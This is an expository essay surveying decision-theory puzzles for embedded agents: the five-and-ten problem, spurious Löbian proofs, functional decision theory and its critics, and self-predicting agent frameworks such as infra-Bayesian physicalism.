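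Demski and Garrabrant admit that this agent's program is biased, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement isn't looking for the best action. A fairer agent would search for proofs about both actions, shortest first, and take the action that comes out better in the first full comparison. In this simple world it takes the $10, because the non-spurious proof is very short.

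However, the honest proof can become longer. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate search program. The agent checks each proof and takes any action that a valid proof shows to be best. The search program looks only for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem, it finds one. The agent confirms that the proof is valid, takes the worse action, and gets 5 instead of 10.

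Slepnev warns that a search program could behave this way by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof has to follow the whole calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. A program that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains that agents can avoid the problem if they don't compare actions. Suppose an agent takes an action once it has proved that the action yields at least $7. If it took the $5 because of such a proof, the proof's conclusion would be false, which can't happen in a sound system. But an agent that wants the most money available also needs to know what the other action would yield, and a statement about the result of an action it doesn't take can be true simply because it doesn't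 take that action.

### Keeping the alternatives open

One of Slepnev's remedies is called playing chicken. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take a certain action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. A sound system can't contain such a proof, so the agent never learns in advance that an action is impossible.

This rules out the spurious proof above, but not all misleading implications. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with two options. Option 1 pays 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and option 2 pays 5. The agent picks option 1 only if Peano Arithmetic proves that picking it leads to 10.

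Option 1 pays 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively option 1 would pay 10. But Peano Arithmetic can prove that if the agent picks option 1, the payoff is 0. Picking option 1 would mean that the agent had found a proof in Peano Arithmetic that this option leads to 10. Peano Arithmetic could also prove that the agent picks option 1, by retracing the agent's search. It would therefore prove that the payoff is 10, and hence that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payoff would be 0. Playing chicken doesn't help here, because the agent never finds a proof that it won't pick option 1. Such a proof would also prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

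An agent that learns from experience can occasionally try each action at random, which researchers call ε-exploration. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this as the counterpart of playing chicken for agents whose beliefs work like prices in a betting market. Without exploration, a trader in this market can bet that taking the $10 would go badly. If the bet moves the price enough that the agent doesn't take the $10, the prediction is never tested, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time.

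Exploration shows what an action leads to when nobody expects it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may not mind a single anomaly, so stealing as an experiment might turn out well. But an applicant whose policy is to steal won't get the job.

Uncertainty about one's own actions doesn't guarantee sensible answers either. In another of their examples, an agent is confident that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects that if it went right, it would also suffer the other effects of the damage, so it goes left even if the right-hand path is better.

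Some proposals hide the agent's program from its own reasoning. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* notes that one of them works by "reintroducing a cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* acknowledges that its own solution defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other. The agent predicts the result of cooperating by imagining itself replaced with a program that always cooperates. An opponent that cooperates only when its cooperation makes the other side cooperate will defect against this replacement, which cooperates regardless. The agent therefore expects the opponent to defect whatever it does, so it defects. Hiding the agent's program makes the five-and-ten problem easy, but the agent's reasoning can then miss how its choice is connected to the behavior of anything that reads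 its program.

### Two calculators and no moves

The five-and-ten problem needs only one agent, but in Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's computation also runs elsewhere. A short argument seems to show that interaction games can't represent the connection between the two instances of the computation.

1. In a game, a component is nothing more than its strategy.
2. Components affect each other only through moves.
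3. A modeller can replace one component's strategy and leave the others as they are.
4. Two calculators that compute 6288 + 1048 display the same number, although no move passes between them.

The first three claims imply that changing what one calculator displays doesn't change what the other displays. A game can therefore express that both display 7336, but not that both would have displayed a different number if the sum had been different.

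This is correct for the basic games, in which any σ can be paired with any τ. But in each of the earlier extensions, one of the claims no longer holds.

When the program calls one strategy twice, its components are no longer independent. Replacing σ changes both the prediction and the act, as logical dependence requires. This happens because the modeller wrote "agent" in both lines, a choice that the strategies alone can't justify. A toy calculator with 7336 painted on its screen matches a working one on a sum that equals 7336 only by coincidence, just as the broken machine that always predicts one-boxing is right about a one-boxer only by coincidence.

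Policy-dependent rules also let the environment change along with the agent. But the modeller has to supply the rule, and could just as easily supply a mistaken one, such as a rule that everyone who would pet a kitten is infected.

If programs send their source code as moves, a component is more than its strategy, and a reader can see that two calculators run the same code. But calculators with completely different designs also agree on the sum, so agreement doesn't require identical code. The game also still lets a modeller change one program's code and keep the other's. A reader who asks what the second program would output if the first had a different output faces the same kind of question as the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

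### Mathematics as a third player

A modeller could instead add a third player called Mathematics, giving up the claim that no moves connect the calculators. Each calculator forwards its sum to Mathematics and displays the reply. If Mathematics always gives the same reply to the same question, the calculators always agree. If it replied 7337 to this sum, both displays would change to 7337.

In Newcomb's problem, let f be the agent's program. The predictor and the agent both query Mathematics for f's output when it faces the boxes. Mathematics returns "one" each time, so the predictor fills the opaque box and the agent takes only that box, receiving $1,000,000.

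This game has the right payoff and order of events, and it explains why the prediction and the act agree. But the agent still has to work out what would happen if it took both boxes, and there are two ways to change the play to represent that.

| What changes | Prediction | Act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the reply and takes both boxes | one | both | $1,001,000 |
| Mathematics replies "both" to the question about f | both | both | $1,000 |

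Two-boxers consider the first change and one-boxers the second, so adding a player hasn't settled their disagreement.

The second change is also hard to define, because the replies of Mathematics are connected. Suppose it replies 7337 to 6288 + 1048 and answers every other question as before. A working calculator that asks for this sum directly now displays 7337, but one that first adds 1000 and then 48 asks about 6288 + 1000 and 7288 + 48, so it still displays 7336. To prevent this disagreement, Mathematics would have to change one of those two replies too, which would conflict with further sums. Following every consequence leads to a contradiction, from which any reply can be derived.

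The same thing happens with predictors. One predictor might ask about a translation of f into another programming language, and another about a shorter program with the same outputs. The rules of the game don't determine whether Mathematics should change its replies about those programs when it changes its reply about f.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, gives a different answer about f. Under this theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that may also appear elsewhere, and ask which output would have the best results.

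Functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory in whether the agent imagines changing a type or a token. The word "moon" contains two tokens of one type, the letter o. A causal decision theorist imagines changing a single token, this agent's act here and now. A functional decision theorist imagines changing the type, and with it every token, including the one in the predictor's model. Everything that doesn't depend on the function's output stays the same. An agent who reasons this way therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent also pets the kitten, because the parasite doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision.

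The theory can also recommend giving up money after the benefit has arrived. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert, which would be as bad for it as losing $1,000,000. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, an agent that has reached the city should keep its money. An agent that knows it will do so can't honestly promise to pay, so it is usually left in the desert and loses $990,000 on average. A functional decision theorist pays and loses $10,990 on average.

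Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that an agent couldn't avoid impossible suppositions by asking, as a modeller does, what would happen if it ran a different program. The predictor has modelled the program that the agent really runs, so the agent would have to suppose that this program had behaved like the other one. They regard the lack of a theory of such suppositions as a technical problem. Mathematicians often reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the supposition may turn out to be contradictory. An agent may also need to answer only limited questions, such as how a predictor would have responded.

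### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the missing theory is a minor detail. He sees no good model for how to suppose something impossible. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd. If agents reason this way, it's true that if functional decision theory recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it's also true that the box would contain a million dollars, or a round square. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem relies on the same feature of logic.

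Schwarz adds that an agent can't coherently be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts them. Abram Demski replied that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from known facts. Demski concedes that logical induction has so far produced something closer to evidential decision theory than to the suppositions that functional decision theory needs.

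It is also unclear what an agent should hold fixed when it supposes that its decision theory recommends a different act. Suppose functional decision theory recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. Schwarz asks whether the theory would still recommend B′ in the second problem if it had recommended A in the first. If not, the agent might choose an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second.

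Schwarz illustrates the consequences of this reasoning with a person deciding whether to have a child, which would make them miserable. The person values being alive and believes their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the person would probably not exist, so the theory recommends having one. A comment on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this conclusion on the grounds that agents who follow such a policy do better on average.

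Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which isn't impossible. This resembles what a modeller does when replacing σ in the program that calls it twice. To use this supposition, though, the agent must already know which parts of the world would be different if it were another kind of agent.

### The bomb and the foreign calculator

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects to the theory's recommendations and to the idea of running the same algorithm. In the best-known example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because a simulation of the agent had taken Right. If the simulation had taken Left, the predictor would have left both boxes empty. The predictor makes a mistake only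 once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take Left, even though the agent can see the bomb.

MacAskill considers this absurd, because the agent knows exactly what each choice will bring and should take the better one. Demski instead judges the policy by the probabilities before the prediction. An agent that would take Left almost never finds a bomb there, and if it complains when it does find one, it is like a gambler who regrets a good bet after losing. On this view, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶ ($100 times a trillion trillion). The disagreement, as in counterfactual mugging, is about when to evaluate the choice, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on what depends on what.

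MacAskill's other objections concern that dependence. A predictor may know only that the agent is Scottish and that Scots tend to one-box. It isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so functional decision theory seems to recommend two-boxing, although the reasons for one-boxing seem as strong as before. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against such weak predictors, but hopes for a theory in which the agent's choice is correlated with the choices of some similar people.

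In the most basic objection, MacAskill argues that only the physical processes are real, and that which algorithm they run depends on how someone interprets their outputs. His example compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign only where the first doesn't. The two run different algorithms if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same algorithm if the foreign country uses it to mark positive numbers. A simulation of an agent would then count as the agent's algorithm under one interpretation and not under another.

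An interaction game avoids this question because whoever wrote the game already decided what its moves mean, for example that a certain mark on a screen is the move 7336. Demski agrees that the question is a serious challenge to functional decision theory, but thinks other theories also need an answer, for instance to decide whether a physical process is suffering.

Demski also argues that causal decision theory can't avoid impossible suppositions. If a complete mathematical description of physics fixes what an agent does, supposing that the agent does something else contradicts that description. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that causal decision theory holds fixed only which things causally depend on the act, and not the initial conditions, so it never has to combine an act with initial conditions that rule it out. Elga's proof about determinism suggests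 that a causal decision theorist who uses this defence can't also keep fixed every opinion about the past and the laws of physics.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also learn about its connections to the rest of the world by predicting itself and the world together. In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent averages its hypotheses, giving more weight to those that have predicted the history h well. The resulting distribution ρ makes two kinds of prediction:

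- ρ(a | h), the probability that the agent itself will take action a;
- ρ(e | h, a), the probability that it will perceive e after taking a.

The agent plans as if the second kind described its environment, so it treats its own action as evidence about everything else, as in evidential decision theory.

Take the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent gives weight w to a universe in which the other player always acts as it does, and the remaining weight to one in which the other player cooperates half the time regardless. In both universes the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The other player then cooperates with probability (1 + w)/2 if the agent cooperates and (1 − w)/2 if it defects. Cooperating is better by

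$1,000,000 × w − $1,000,

so the agent cooperates if w is above 0.1%.

The full version of the framework gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the modeller doesn't have to mark where the second copy is. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these weights always create some statistical connection between an agent's policy and its environment.

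The framework also defines new kinds of equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, unlike a Nash equilibrium, each player accounts for how its choices are actually connected with the other players' choices, so twins can cooperate. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy is best according to that player's own beliefs about these connections, which may be mistaken. If every agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and under further conditions they approach an embedded one. To include the true universe among the hypotheses, the framework uses either a reflective oracle or a new "reflective universal inductor", which can predict universes containing agents that use the same inductor.

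The agent gives every action some probability, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty, so it never divides by zero. Everitt and colleagues had already required the same of an agent's model of itself, even when its real policy is deterministic. An agent can meet this requirement by including, among the universes it considers possible, one in which everything happens at random. Its expectations about an action it never takes would then be well defined, but they might not be sensible, because they could come mostly from that universe. The agent with the cosmic ray similarly expects only damage on the right-hand path.

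These agents also don't distinguish shared computation from other correlations. If petting a kitten is evidence of infection, they don't pet it. Meulemans and colleagues set aside functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions and has little in common with how current AI models make predictions. A commenter on their work calls these agents "updateful", meaning that they judge each choice by what they know at the time. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent refuses to pay once the coin has landed tails.

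In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the universe from outside, as physics does. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in that universe where the code is running. It should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. Filan interviews Kosoy about the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

Kosoy illustrates why this matters with an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel. If the AI's hypotheses describe only what it sees, "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is almost as simple as ordinary physics. Described from outside the AI, the same hypothesis is much more complicated, because it makes the laws of physics depend on one camera.

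In terms of the program with two calls, the theory is an attempt to find the calls in a description of the world that doesn't label them. This requires a criterion for when part of the world is running a given program, which would have to settle the case of MacAskill's foreign calculator.
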